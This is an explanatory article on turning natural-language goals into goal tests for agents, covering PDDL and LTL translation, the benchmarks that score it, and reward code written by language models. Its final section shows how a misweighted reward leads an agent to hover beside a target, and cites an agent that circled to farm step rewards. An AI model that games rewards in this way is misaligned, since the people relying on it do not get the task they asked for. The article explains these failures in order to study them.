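# Grounding natural-language goals in an agent's perception and action

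## What a goal in words has to become before an agent can use it

Grounding a natural-language goal means connecting a request in ordinary words to what an agent can perceive and do, so that the agent can pursue the goal and detect when it has succeeded. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a simulated house or a program that operates other software. *Grounding natural language instructions to semantic goal representations for abstraction and generalization* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) defines language grounding broadly as the problem of mapping instructions to robot behaviour. The paper treats the choice of how to represent a command's objective as crucial to success.

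The household instruction "wash dishes with dishwasher" doesn't specify which objects count as the dishes, whether the job requires soap, or what the kitchen looks like when the job is over. A language model can supply much of this as further text, for example by listing the steps or explaining what dish soap is for. Even with this text, the agent has to compare the words with the kitchen. For that it needs a goal test, a procedure that determines whether, or how far, a goal holds in a given situation.

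### The vocabulary of planning

Automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs find courses of action, defines these ideas exactly. A state describes how things are at one moment. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models that make decisions for simulated household agents, builds each state from a fixed, finite set of objects and a set of predicates. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of particular objects, such as is-open(cabinet1) or is-on(rag0, window3). An action is a named operation on objects, such as soak(rag0), that leads from one state to another.

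Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition of a planning task. It has five parts:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function γ, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state;
- a start state s₀;
- a set G of goal states within S, which does not include s₀.

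The transition function is undefined for some pairs of state and action, which means the action is inapplicable in that state. For example, an agent cannot put a plate into a dishwasher whose door is shut. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if every action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produce, and valid if it is executable and its final state is in G. A planner is a program that searches for a valid plan.

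G is a set of states because a goal leaves most of the world unspecified. Suppose a toy kitchen has ten independent yes-or-no features, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A goal that fixes five of the features is satisfied by 2⁵ = 32 of those states, and the agent may finish in any of them. If the goal doesn't fix whether the radio is on or the window is open, for example, either can be left either way. Nobody could list every member of G for a kitchen of realistic size, so designers write a goal test instead, and G is the set of states that pass it.

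A plan is a fixed list of actions, so one unexpected event can make it fail. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, so it can also cover unexpected situations. In recent robots the policy is usually a trained network. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions, and the planner or training process then looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Any goal test can be turned into a simple reward function that gives 1 when the test passes and 0 otherwise. Inferring success from reward is less reliable, because a reward function can also reward speed or partial progress, and an agent may then collect a high total without reaching the goal.

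Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of final states. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the example of an instruction to place a sealed sample container in a cabinet, keep it upright, and close the cabinet. Its goal test combines five predicates: the container is inside the cabinet, something supports it, the gripper has released it, it is upright, and the cabinet is closed. The support and release conditions rule out a robot that stops while still holding the container in the right spot. But a container that fell over on the way and was upright again at the end would pass all five, so "keep it upright" must also apply throughout the move.

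### The dishwasher goal

The dishwasher instruction belongs to Li and colleagues' benchmark, whose household scenes come from a simulator named VirtualHome. Each instruction has a reference goal, which researchers treat as the right answer when they score a language model's output. Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, print the one for "wash dishes with dishwasher":

| Part of the goal | Conditions |
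|---|---|
| Object states | dishwasher CLOSED; dishwasher ON |
| Relations | ON(plate, dishwasher); ON(cup, dishwasher); ON(dish_soap, dishwasher) |
| Actions | none |

The label ON has two uses here. As a state, it means that the machine is running, and as a relation, it locates one object relative to another, where English would say "in the dishwasher". The order of the objects in a relation matters, so ON(dishwasher, plate) would be a mistake.

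The goal does not include walking to the kitchen or opening the door, because both are steps toward it. An agent already in the kitchen can skip the walk and get the same result with the dishes. A few goals in the benchmark do require an action, such as SLEEP, because no object state would express what the person asked for.

The table doesn't include clean dishes, either. An agent meets the reference goal as soon as the loaded dishwasher starts running. The five conditions are an adequate proxy for clean dishes as long as the dishwasher works.

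### Four stages, and an error at each

Between the sentence and the finished job lie the words themselves, the representation of the goal, the reading of the scene and the action.

A command can misstate the goal before any machine processes it. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, showed online workers videos of a simulated robot and asked them to type the command they would have given it. Some named the wrong room, sending a chair to the green room when the video showed the blue one. Even if every later stage works perfectly, the chair then ends up in the wrong place. Similarly, someone in a kitchen might type "dishwasher" out of habit when the china on the counter needs washing by hand.

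A language model that translates a goal into predicates may leave out a condition, such as ON(dish_soap, dishwasher). Lei and Liang point out that the result is still well formed. A planner will therefore accept it, and the dishwasher will run without soap. People leave a great deal unsaid when they state a goal, and Li and colleagues found that language models often miss these unstated conditions. Their example is "put the turkey on the table", which means putting the turkey on a plate and the plate on the table.

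The agent then has to check the goal against the scene. In a simulator it can read the exact state, but a robot has to use camera images, and perhaps touch, to estimate whether the door is closed. *Physical AI* notes that its cabinet door may look closed without having latched, and a goal test that relied on the camera alone would still return CLOSED. The paper therefore allows the test to return "unknown" as well as true or false, so that the agent can look again or ask.

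An agent with the right goal and a correct reading of the scene can still get the action wrong. Its gripper may close on air beside the plate, or its plan may put the plate in before opening the door. Li and colleagues tested 18 language models and found that plans commonly left out a necessary step, as in the second example, often because the model had overlooked a precondition.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how much difficulty acting adds. They described 50 tasks in English, kept each task's formal model hidden, and checked every action against it. When the language models had to write a whole plan in advance, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step, and a single inapplicable action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The step-by-step agents could have worked out a full plan first and then followed it, so the loss came from how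 they acted. They changed the state far more often than they inspected it. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was already old, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

These errors can look alike to an observer, because the plates are dirty in each case, but they need different repairs. If a word was wrong, the agent should ask the person about it. If the goal lacks a condition, the goal needs correcting. If the agent is unsure about the door, it should look again, and if a grasp fails, it should try again.

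A language model can also write the goal sentence. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model splits a goal into subgoals. For a stained fridge, these might be that the cloth is wet, the agent holds the cloth, the agent is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. An agent that runs for a long time may also write its own next task in words. Each of these sentences needs a goal test, just as a human request does. A mistaken subgoal does the same damage as a typing error, and the person who gave the original task may never see it.

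### Early systems

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, developed at MIT between 1968 and 1970, took typed English commands about toy blocks on a table and carried them out with a simulated arm. Winograd (1973) explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that the program stored its world as a database of simple facts, such as B1 is a block, B1 is red, and B1 supports B2. It turned a phrase such as "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short procedure that ran against the database. The same procedure could search for an object that fitted the phrase or test whether a particular object did. Winograd could therefore define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, ask whether there were any (there were none), and have the program build one from the same definition. When he told it to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it did not understand which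 one he meant. All this depended on the program having what Winograd called "complete information about the basic properties of objects". SHRDLU could not misread the scene, because the database defined the scene and there was no camera. Winograd did not write the program for use with a real robot.

Later researchers had to decide what a command to a robot should turn into. Some systems translated words directly into a sequence of actions. That suits "go three steps south", but it fails when the world changes. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of wind moving the object a robot is about to pick up. A robot that has the goal, and not just the steps, can plan again. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues mapped commands to reward functions instead, and they could transfer what the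 system had learned to a robot with a different set of actions. In the 2017 system of Arumugam and colleagues, a neural network turned "Take the block to blue room" into the goal "blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue", a lookup table replaced roomIsBlue with whichever room was blue in the current layout, and a planner found the route. Because the goal kept the colour and not a room number, the network needed no retraining when two rooms swapped places. On 3,047 typed commands, the best network picked the right reward function 80% of the time, against 27% for a method from machine translation. The drawback was that the set of tasks was fixed. Karamcheti and colleagues assumed that the designers knew every possible task in advance, and their system had just six templates, four for moving in a direction and two for goals, so it could not represent a command about dish soap.

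### Scoring a goal that is partly right

When the goal is chosen from a short menu, each answer is right or wrong, so the percentage of right answers is a fair score. A goal made of several conditions can be partly right, so researchers count true positives (conditions in both the output and the reference goal), false positives (conditions only in the output) and false negatives (conditions only in the reference goal).

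Suppose a model answers the dishwasher instruction with six conditions. Four are correct: the machine is CLOSED, it is ON, and the plate and the cup are in it. The other two are that the dishwasher is OPEN and that the agent is in the kitchen, both left over from the steps. The soap is missing. Precision, the share of the output that is right, is 4/6, or 0.67. Recall, the share of the reference goal that the output covers, is 4/5, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which comes to the same thing as

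F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 8 / (8 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.73.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that listed 100 conditions, including all five correct ones, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.53, while F1 would be below 0.10.

F1 measures how closely an output resembles the reference goal, which doesn't guarantee that the goal is usable. The output that scored 0.73 requires the dishwasher to be OPEN and CLOSED at the same time. No state satisfies both conditions, so a planner could not find a way to reach the goal.

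### Five answers and four questions

Researchers have used the words of a goal in five ways. The words can become a logical condition, a set of predicates like those in the dishwasher table, which a planner can check and work towards. A language model can write the goal test as a program that computes from the state whether, or how far, the goal holds. The words can become a question for a vision-language model, which takes text with images or video and answers in text. The model then judges from images or video of the agent whether it has succeeded. The words can also remain an instruction that the agent acts on directly. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a policy network that takes an instruction and camera images and outputs robot movements. Finally, the agent can treat the words as evidence of what a person wants, and weigh them against other evidence before it acts.

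These answers differ on four questions. Do the words refer to things in the agent's world or only to other words (what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem)? Can the agent tell when a goal is impossible, such as when the kitchen has no dishwasher? How does an error in the words, or a harmless rephrasing, affect the agent's behaviour? What does an agent do when it becomes very good at passing a goal test that is slightly wrong, such as one that checks for a running dishwasher instead of clean plates?

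## Translating the words into logical conditions

One view of grounding is that a language model should only translate the request into a logical condition, such as the five-part dishwasher goal, and leave a planner to work out how to achieve it. The main argument for this is that planners can offer guarantees. Many are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists. If the goal and the planner's model of the world are both right, the plan will reach the goal without relying on the language model to choose the steps.

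The goal is also short enough for a person to read before the robot moves. Looking over five conditions is easier than following a long plan and guessing what it is for. A program can check a plan from any source against the same conditions. If the world changes, the planner can reuse the goal to make a new plan.

When researchers first made this argument for large language models, they based it partly on the models' poor planning. The models have since improved, but most of the argument still holds, because a better model's plan still needs checking, and a program can only check it against a goal that the program can evaluate.

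### The dishwasher goal in PDDL

Planners usually read goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the predicates and the actions, and it stays the same from task to task. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The dishwasher goal could look like this:

```
(:goal (and (closed dishwasher)
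            (turned-on dishwasher)
            (on plate dishwasher)
            (on cup dishwasher)
            (on dish_soap dishwasher)))
```

The first word in each inner bracket is a predicate, and the words after it are the objects it applies to. The word "and" means that all five conditions must be met. The benchmark's label ON had two uses, so "turned-on" is used here for the running machine.

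Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, define such tasks with sets. A state s is the set of propositions that are true at one moment, and the goal g is also a set of propositions. The goal test is whether g ⊆ s, that is, whether everything in the goal is true in the state. Each action a has three lists: the preconditions pre(a), the propositions it makes true, add(a), and the ones it makes false, del(a). An agent can perform the action if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

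γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Suppose loading the plate requires (holding plate) and (open dishwasher), deletes (holding plate) and adds (on plate dishwasher). An agent holding the plate with the door shut cannot load it yet. A planner can determine from these lists alone that the agent must first open the door, and must close it later because the goal includes (closed dishwasher).

### Order and prohibition in temporal logic

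This PDDL goal describes only the final state. An instruction such as "go to the store, but only after the bank" also restricts how the agent reaches that state. For such instructions, researchers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), in which a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states, one per time step.

| Operator | Holds at a given step if |
|---|---|
| ¬φ (not) | φ does not hold |
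| φ ∧ ψ (and) | both hold |
| φ ∨ ψ (or) | at least one holds |
| φ → ψ (implies) | φ does not hold, or ψ does |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before then |
| F φ (finally) | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ (globally) | φ holds now and at every later step |

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, present a system named Lang2LTL that translates the bank-and-store instruction as

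F(A) ∧ (¬A U B),

where A means that the robot is at the store and B that it is at the bank. The first half makes the robot reach the store at some point. Without it, the robot could visit the bank and stop. The second half keeps the robot out of the store until it reaches the bank. The sequence street, bank, street, store satisfies the formula. The sequence street, store, bank, store does not, because the robot enters the store before it has been to the bank.

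Prohibitions use G. If C means that the robot is on First Street, G ¬C means that it must never go there. The sample container from *Physical AI* had to stay upright on its way into a cabinet, which can be written as F(inside ∧ closed) ∧ G upright.

A planner typically converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. For the bank and the store, the stages are "no bank yet", "bank visited" and "finished", plus a dead end for a robot that enters the store before the bank. The planner then looks for a route through the city that leads to "finished" in the diagram.

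It is easy to write a formula that is slightly wrong. To send a robot to the store at least twice, someone might write F(A ∧ X F A), which requires the robot to be at the store at one step and again at some later step. But a robot that stands in the store for two time steps satisfies this formula. The formula F(A ∧ F(¬A ∧ F A)) works because it requires the robot to leave between visits.

### LLM+P, Lang2LTL and LIMP

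*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the PDDL problem file. A human expert supplied the domain file and one worked example, and a standard planner found the plan. The method was tested on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In the block-stacking tasks, LLM+P found the shortest plan 90% of the time. GPT-4 planning alone, given an example, found the shortest plan 15% of the time and a correct plan of any length 30% of the time. In the cocktail-mixing tasks, GPT-4 alone solved none, while LLM+P solved all 20 once the planner no longer had to find the shortest plan. Both scored zero in the floor-painting domain.

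Most of LLM+P's failures came from the translation. GPT-4 left out facts about the starting state, such as which floor tiles were next to each other, so the planner found no solution. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved nothing in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 got the goal right but used a made-up predicate, "empty", instead of the domain's "arm-empty", and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. Errors like these are at least visible, because the planner stops.

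Lang2LTL, by Liu and colleagues, splits the translation into three steps. A language model first picks out the phrases that refer to places, such as "the store on Main Street". The system then matches each phrase to the closest entry in a map database, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). Finally, it replaces the places with letters, and a model translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into a formula. This model's input contains no landmark names, so the system can move to a new city without retraining. Across 21 cities, the first two steps were each about 98% accurate. Translation was less accurate, particularly for formulas whose structure was not in the training data.

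Lang2LTL needs a database of landmarks in advance. In 2024, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, dropped that requirement with a system named LIMP, which looks for the objects an instruction mentions in camera images of the building. GPT-4 first writes an ordinary LTL formula and then a second one whose predicates (near, pick and release) correspond to the robot's skills. Descriptions of objects can nest, so "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove" becomes

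yellow cabinet :: isabove(fridge :: isnextto(stove)).

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions. On the 39 that combined spatial descriptions with an order or a prohibition, 79% of its plans satisfied every constraint. Two rival systems, one that had a language model plan in text and one that had it write control code, each reached 38%. All three systems used the same GPT-4 model and object-finding software, so the difference probably comes from LIMP's formula and planner. The rival systems could put subgoals in sequence but had trouble avoiding one thing while approaching another.

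LIMP scored 76% on 25 instructions in more complex language, compared with 96% for the text planner. In one of these instructions, a speaker who likes fruit asks for "something I would like" on the sofa. The system has to infer that an apple would do, and Quartey and colleagues did not design LIMP's translation step to make that kind of inference.

### Well-formed goals and correct goals

A program can confirm that a goal is grammatical PDDL and that a planner can solve it, but neither test compares the goal with the request. Zuo and colleagues therefore built *Planetarium*, a benchmark that pairs 145,918 descriptions with reference PDDL, and wrote a program that decides whether two problem files mean the same thing.

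Many different files can describe the same task, so comparing their text would not work. One file may state that the bottom block of a tower is on the table, while another leaves this out because it follows from the rest. The program first adds to each goal everything that must be true in every goal state the agent can reach. It then represents each file as a graph of objects and propositions, and searches for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical.

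With no worked example, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files followed the grammar and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Many of the errors were formal slips. GPT-4o and the other models kept adding object types to domains that do not use them, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, still cites the benchmark's 2024 range of 24.8% to 34.2% when it names specification as the bottleneck for safe agents. Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave each model one worked example and up to two chances to repair its file. A file was accepted if it passed the grammar and domain checks, a planner solved it, a validator confirmed the plan, and a second language-model call, the critic, judged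 it faithful to the description.

| Model | *Planetarium* tasks: accepted | *Planetarium* tasks: correct | Tasks with time or numbers: accepted | Tasks with time or numbers: matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 42% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

On the *Planetarium* tasks, the gap between well-formed and correct files has almost closed. The poor results in the last column reflect a much stricter measure. It requires the same objects, facts, goal and optimisation target as the reference file, allowing only for renamed objects, but a file can differ from the reference and still be correct. Some of the mismatches were real errors, such as a missing instruction to minimise time or cost, but nobody has counted how many.

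The descriptions in both halves of the table state nearly everything the file needs, typically by listing which block is on which. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users do not write like this.

### Requests that leave things out

The Embodied Agent Interface, the benchmark that contains the dishwasher instruction, uses instructions that are closer to ordinary requests. Its goal interpretation task gives a language model the initial state and an instruction, and asks for the conditions that should hold at the end, plus any required actions in order. One example in embodied-agent-eval's *Goal Interpretation* documentation is to clean some trays, a bowl and a refrigerator with a rag, then leave the rag by the sink. The model has to link each noun to a numbered object, such as fridge 97. The scoring program records invented objects, invented states and formatting errors separately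 from missing or extra conditions.

Lei and Liang report low scores for models without special training. Over all 342 household items, DeepSeek-V3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.318, and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons step by step before it answers, reached 0.434.

They then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 274 items from 21 kinds of household task. They tested it on the other 68 items, from five kinds of task that were not in the training set. Fine-tuning raised F1 on those items from 0.258 to 0.716. Part of this gain must come from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as leaving intermediate steps out of the goal.

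The second stage of their method starts from the observation that a model's first answer is often not its best. Normally a model picks the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, which is known as greedy decoding. An early choice can lock it into a worse goal. Lei and Liang collected nine outputs per item, one greedy and eight sampled at random from the model's probabilities, and removed duplicates. Each remaining candidate y gets a score, the average log-probability of its tokens given the input x:

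s(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Dividing by the length |y| reduces the advantage of short answers. The system returns the candidate with the highest score.

Further training teaches the model to give better candidates higher scores. The quality of a candidate, U(y), is its F1 plus a quarter of the F1 for relations alone. The training procedure pairs the best candidate y⁺ with each worse one y⁻ and computes the loss

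ln(1 + eᶻ), where z = s(y⁻) − s(y⁺) + 0.1 × [U(y⁺) − U(y⁻)].

The loss decreases as the best candidate's lead in score grows. The last term requires a larger lead when the difference in quality is larger. Lei and Liang average this loss over the pairs and add the ordinary fine-tuning loss so that the model keeps learning from the reference goals.

For one dishwasher item, the nine outputs came down to three different goals:

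| Candidate | Left out | F1 | F1, relations only | Score before ranking training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | dish soap | 0.889 | 0.800 | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| 2 | dish soap, cup | 0.750 | 0.500 | −0.0221 | −0.0236 |
| 3 | nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.0143 | −0.0139 |

Candidate 1 has four of the five conditions and no extra ones, so its F1 is 8/(8 + 0 + 1) = 0.889. Its quality U is 0.889 + 0.25 × 0.800 = 1.089, compared with 1.25 for candidate 3. That gives z = −0.0173 + 0.0143 + 0.0161 = 0.0131 and a loss of 0.700. For candidate 2, z is 0.0297 and the loss is 0.708. The two losses and their slopes are nearly equal, so in this example the quality term hardly changes how strongly each pair affects training.

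The complete goal already had the highest score before the ranking training. Greedy decoding missed it, but generating several candidates was enough to recover it.

Across the 68 items, ranking raised F1 from 0.716 to 0.736. A selector that always used the reference goals to pick the best candidate would have reached 0.823, so the model often generates a better goal than the one the system returns. Relations were the hardest throughout, scoring 0.642 even after ranking.

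The gain of 0.020 is too small to rely on. It comes from one random seed and 68 items, 13 of them about washing dishes with a dishwasher, and Lei and Liang had inspected those items repeatedly during development. Direct preference optimisation, a standard preference-training method, scored 0.735. The DeepSeek scores cover all 342 items under a different scoring protocol, so they are not comparable with the fine-tuned model's 0.716. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 also date from 2024, so the low scores may be weak evidence about current frontier models.

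### Goals written by game testers

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, get much higher scores on informal goals. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, mostly for testing video games. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

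These goals are more explicit than "wash dishes with dishwasher". For example, "Reduce the gun's total ammo to zero" nearly spells out its logical condition. The grading was also more lenient, because a PDDL expert accepted any correct version, while the Embodied Agent Interface compares each answer with one reference goal. Part of the gap between 0.434 and 96% therefore comes from the scoring.

Half of the 90 goals, such as "jump ten times" and "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay", had no correct translation, because the domain file lacked the necessary predicates or because the goal was ambiguous. The right answer was to explain that PDDL could not express the goal. Each model still produced a PDDL goal for between two and four of these 45. The models had done this much more often before Balyo and colleagues expanded the prompt with a list of possible reasons for refusing.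 A false translation is worse than a refusal because the planner may well solve it, and the tester will then wrongly believe that the game has passed the intended test.

### Checking the goal against what the person meant

The main objection to translation is that a well-formed goal can be the wrong goal, and no logic checker compares it with what the person meant. A parser checks the grammar, a planner checks that a plan exists, and a validator checks the plan against the goal. A goal that omits the dish soap the person asked for passes all three. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model generate code that yields syntactically correct LTL, but the formula can still put the store before the bank when the person wanted the bank first.

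LIMP lets users check the goal by translating it back into words. It turns the stages of its automaton into English sentences and shows them to the user along with the objects it has identified. If the user objects, GPT-4 writes a new formula. Fixed rules produce the English, so it describes the formula that the robot will follow, including any mistakes. A summary written by a language model could repeat the model's original misreading of the request. Quartey and colleagues ran their experiments without this step, so their results don't show how many errors users would catch. A wrong condition should be fairly easy to spot in a list, but a missing one, such as the soap, is harder because the user has to think of it unprompted.

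Another approach is to sample several translations and look for agreement. In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) sampled five outputs per item on the same household benchmark, discarded the malformed ones, and chose the most common goal. F1 rose from 21.4% to 34.3% for one 7-billion-parameter model. For the other, Qwen2.5-7B, it rose only from 24.2% to 26.5%, and the scores for object states and relations fell slightly. Voting removes random errors but keeps those a model makes most of the time, such as leaving out the soap.

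A second language model could compare the goal with the request, as the critic in Rosa and colleagues' system does. They checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, little better than chance. In the other 11, the critic had accepted 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones. A stronger model than this critic, GPT-4.1 mini, may do better, but they report no such audit for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

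That leaves human review, which the logical form makes easier because the reviewer has only a handful of conditions to read. An expert can also write some of the requirements into the domain file. Suppose the file has a predicate "clean" and specifies that running the machine cleans the dishes only if there is soap inside. The goal can then be just (clean plate) and (clean cup), and the planner will add the soap. The expert writes that rule once, so the language model doesn't have to include soap in the goal for every request. The rule can also be wrong, and a real robot would need some way to tell whether a plate is clean.

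## Having the language model write the goal test as a program

A logical condition such as (on plate dishwasher) is false both for a plate one centimetre above the rack and for a plate still on the table. A program can instead return the plate's distance to the rack or how many of eight plates are inside. It can also check that the water stayed above 60 °C for ten minutes. Some extensions of PDDL handle numbers too, but a program can compute almost anything the state allows.

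Partial credit matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that led to reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. When rewarded only for reaching the square, the agents succeeded 2.3% of the time, because they rarely completed the whole sequence by chance. Adding hand-written rewards for progress along the way, a technique called reward shaping, raised the success rate to 100%.

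Reward functions also suit the text that language models are trained on. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, point out that people tend to describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, rather than the torque on its hip motor. Language models are trained on plenty of text about outcomes and very little about torques. If the model writes a reward function for the outcome, an optimiser can compute the motor commands.

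Running the code exposes some mistakes right away. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fed error messages back to the model, and the share of faulty programs fell from 10% to almost zero.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) takes the argument furthest, proposing that people should only describe the behaviour they want and leave the code to the model. One of its examples is "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions". The code for that sentence has to specify how much delay to accept to avoid one collision. The sentence doesn't give a figure, so the model has to choose one.

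### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

Yu and colleagues' system calls GPT-4 twice. The first call expands the request into a fuller description of the motion, following a template. The second turns the description into code that sets the numbers in a reward function of this form:

R(s, a) = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from meeting one requirement and equals zero when the robot meets it. The parameter ψᵢ is the target, nᵢ converts rᵢ to a nonnegative magnitude, and wᵢ is the weight. For body height h, r = h − ψ. If the target is 0.5 m, the robot stands at 0.3 m and the weight is 2, the term contributes −0.4. At 0.45 m it contributes only −0.1, so the robot's score improves as it rises, even before it reaches the target.

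Without any training, a controller searches at each moment for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the next short stretch of time, carries out the beginning of that sequence, and searches again. The user can therefore watch the robot and correct it with a remark such as "Lift it even higher".

The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for an alternative in which the language model called ready-made skills such as moving the hand to a position. When Yu and colleagues left out the first call and asked for a drawer to be opened, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. That reward correctly tests whether the drawer is open, but it guides the robot poorly. A reward function often has to both test for the goal and guide the robot towards it.

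Yu and colleagues supplied the reward terms and let the model set only their weights and targets. In Text2Reward, GPT-4 instead writes the whole reward function, including stages such as "approach, then grasp, then lift", from a description of the environment written as Python classes. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on this function. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards.

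After training, the user watches videos of the robot and comments in ordinary words. In one trial, the instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. The robot lay down, but with the wrong side up for the user. The user explained this in a sentence, and the next version of the code corrected it. The first version was consistent with the instruction, which didn't specify which side should face up, so debugging could not have revealed what the user wanted.

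### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revision as well:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables, such as positions and speeds, and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 reads this code together with the task description.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some crash, but even if half of them did, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536.
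3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each function that runs, and a separate fitness function scores how well each policy does the task.
4. The system picks the function whose policy scored highest. It reports in text how each term of that function, and the fitness score, changed over the course of training.
5. GPT-4 reads the report and writes 16 new versions of the best function. It may change a weight, rewrite a term or add one.

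For each task, Ma and colleagues made five runs of five rounds each, generating up to 400 reward functions. The report on individual terms matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term is at fault. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, the average result on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with human-written rewards on 29 simulated tasks. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the training settings were chosen to suit those rewards. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka equalled or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. This was still a strong result for a 2023 model. A few of Eureka's rewards correlated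 negatively with the human ones yet produced much better policies.

However, people supplied the fitness function in step 3, which for the 20 tasks in the second benchmark was a true-or-false test of success. Eureka therefore automated the shaping but relied on people for the goal test. A person who asks for clean dishes has not written a fitness function, and the loop cannot choose among the 16 candidates without one.

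Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's written comments. They taught a simulated humanoid to run this way, then asked 20 people to compare it with the humanoid that had the best fitness score. A large majority preferred the one trained on comments, although it ran a little slower, so the fitness score had left out something people cared about.

### One wrong weight

Suppose a robot arm has to put a plate into a slot in the dishwasher rack. A language model might write:

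```
def reward(state):
    d = distance(state.plate, state.slot)
    closeness = max(0, 1 - d)
    placed = state.plate_in_slot and not state.gripper_holds_plate
    return 0.02 * closeness + 10 * placed
```

The variable d is the distance in metres between the plate and the slot. Closeness is 0 when the plate is a metre or more away and rises to 1 as the plate reaches the slot. Placed, the goal test, is 1 when the plate is in the slot and the gripper has let go, and 0 otherwise. The last line gives a small reward for closeness at every time step and a large one for finishing. The attempt ends when the robot places the plate, or after 100 steps.

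Say the plate starts a metre away, and the robot takes 20 steps to bring it within 5 cm of the slot at a steady speed. It can now place the plate on the next step, or hold it there until time runs out. The total rewards are:

| Weight on closeness | Place the plate at step 21 | Hold it beside the slot until step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 17.2 |

With a weight of 0.02, the robot gets far more reward for finishing than for waiting beside the slot. With a weight of 0.2, it gets 0.19 for every step it spends beside the slot, which over 80 steps comes to 15.2, more than the reward for finishing. The better it learns to maximize this reward, the more reliably it will stand there holding the plate. Waiting becomes more rewarding than finishing at a weight of about 0.13, but nothing in the code marks that threshold, and both versions run and contain the same correct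 goal test.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of mistake in generated code. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this reward, and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

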